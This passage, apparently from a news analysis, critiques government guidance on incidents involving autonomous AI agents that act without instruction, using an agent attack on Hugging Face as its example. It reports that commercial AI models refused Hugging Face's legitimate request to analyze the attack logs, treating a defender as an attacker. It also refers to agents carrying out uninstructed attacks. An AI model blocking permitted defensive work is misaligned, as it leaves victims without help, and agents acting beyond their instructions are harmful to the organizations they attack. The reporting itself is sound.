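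The agencies wrote primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy them. All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government, so a company can choose not to report an incident unless a law requires it to. The agencies left a scheme for scoring severity to future work, so two companies could disagree about whether the same action was "significant".

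Another criticism of the guide, that it neglects victims, is only partly fair. The guide's practices are tasks for the organization that runs the agents, not the one they attack, but they include coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. Such a channel wouldn't have helped Hugging Face at first, because it didn't know which company to contact. A victim also can't apply the test for "uninstructed", because it sees what the agents do but not what they were told.

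Hugging Face also had trouble getting an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, a problem an operator wouldn't have had. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Restrictions on hacking tools have long had the same problem. Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model instead, and OpenAI later accepted the company into its program for trusted defenders.

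Other texts revised since July have dealt with agents unevenly. OWASP ranked excessive agency higher in August, but CISA's September revision of its insider threat guide didn't add agents as a kind of insider. CISA nevertheless helped write the October guidance.
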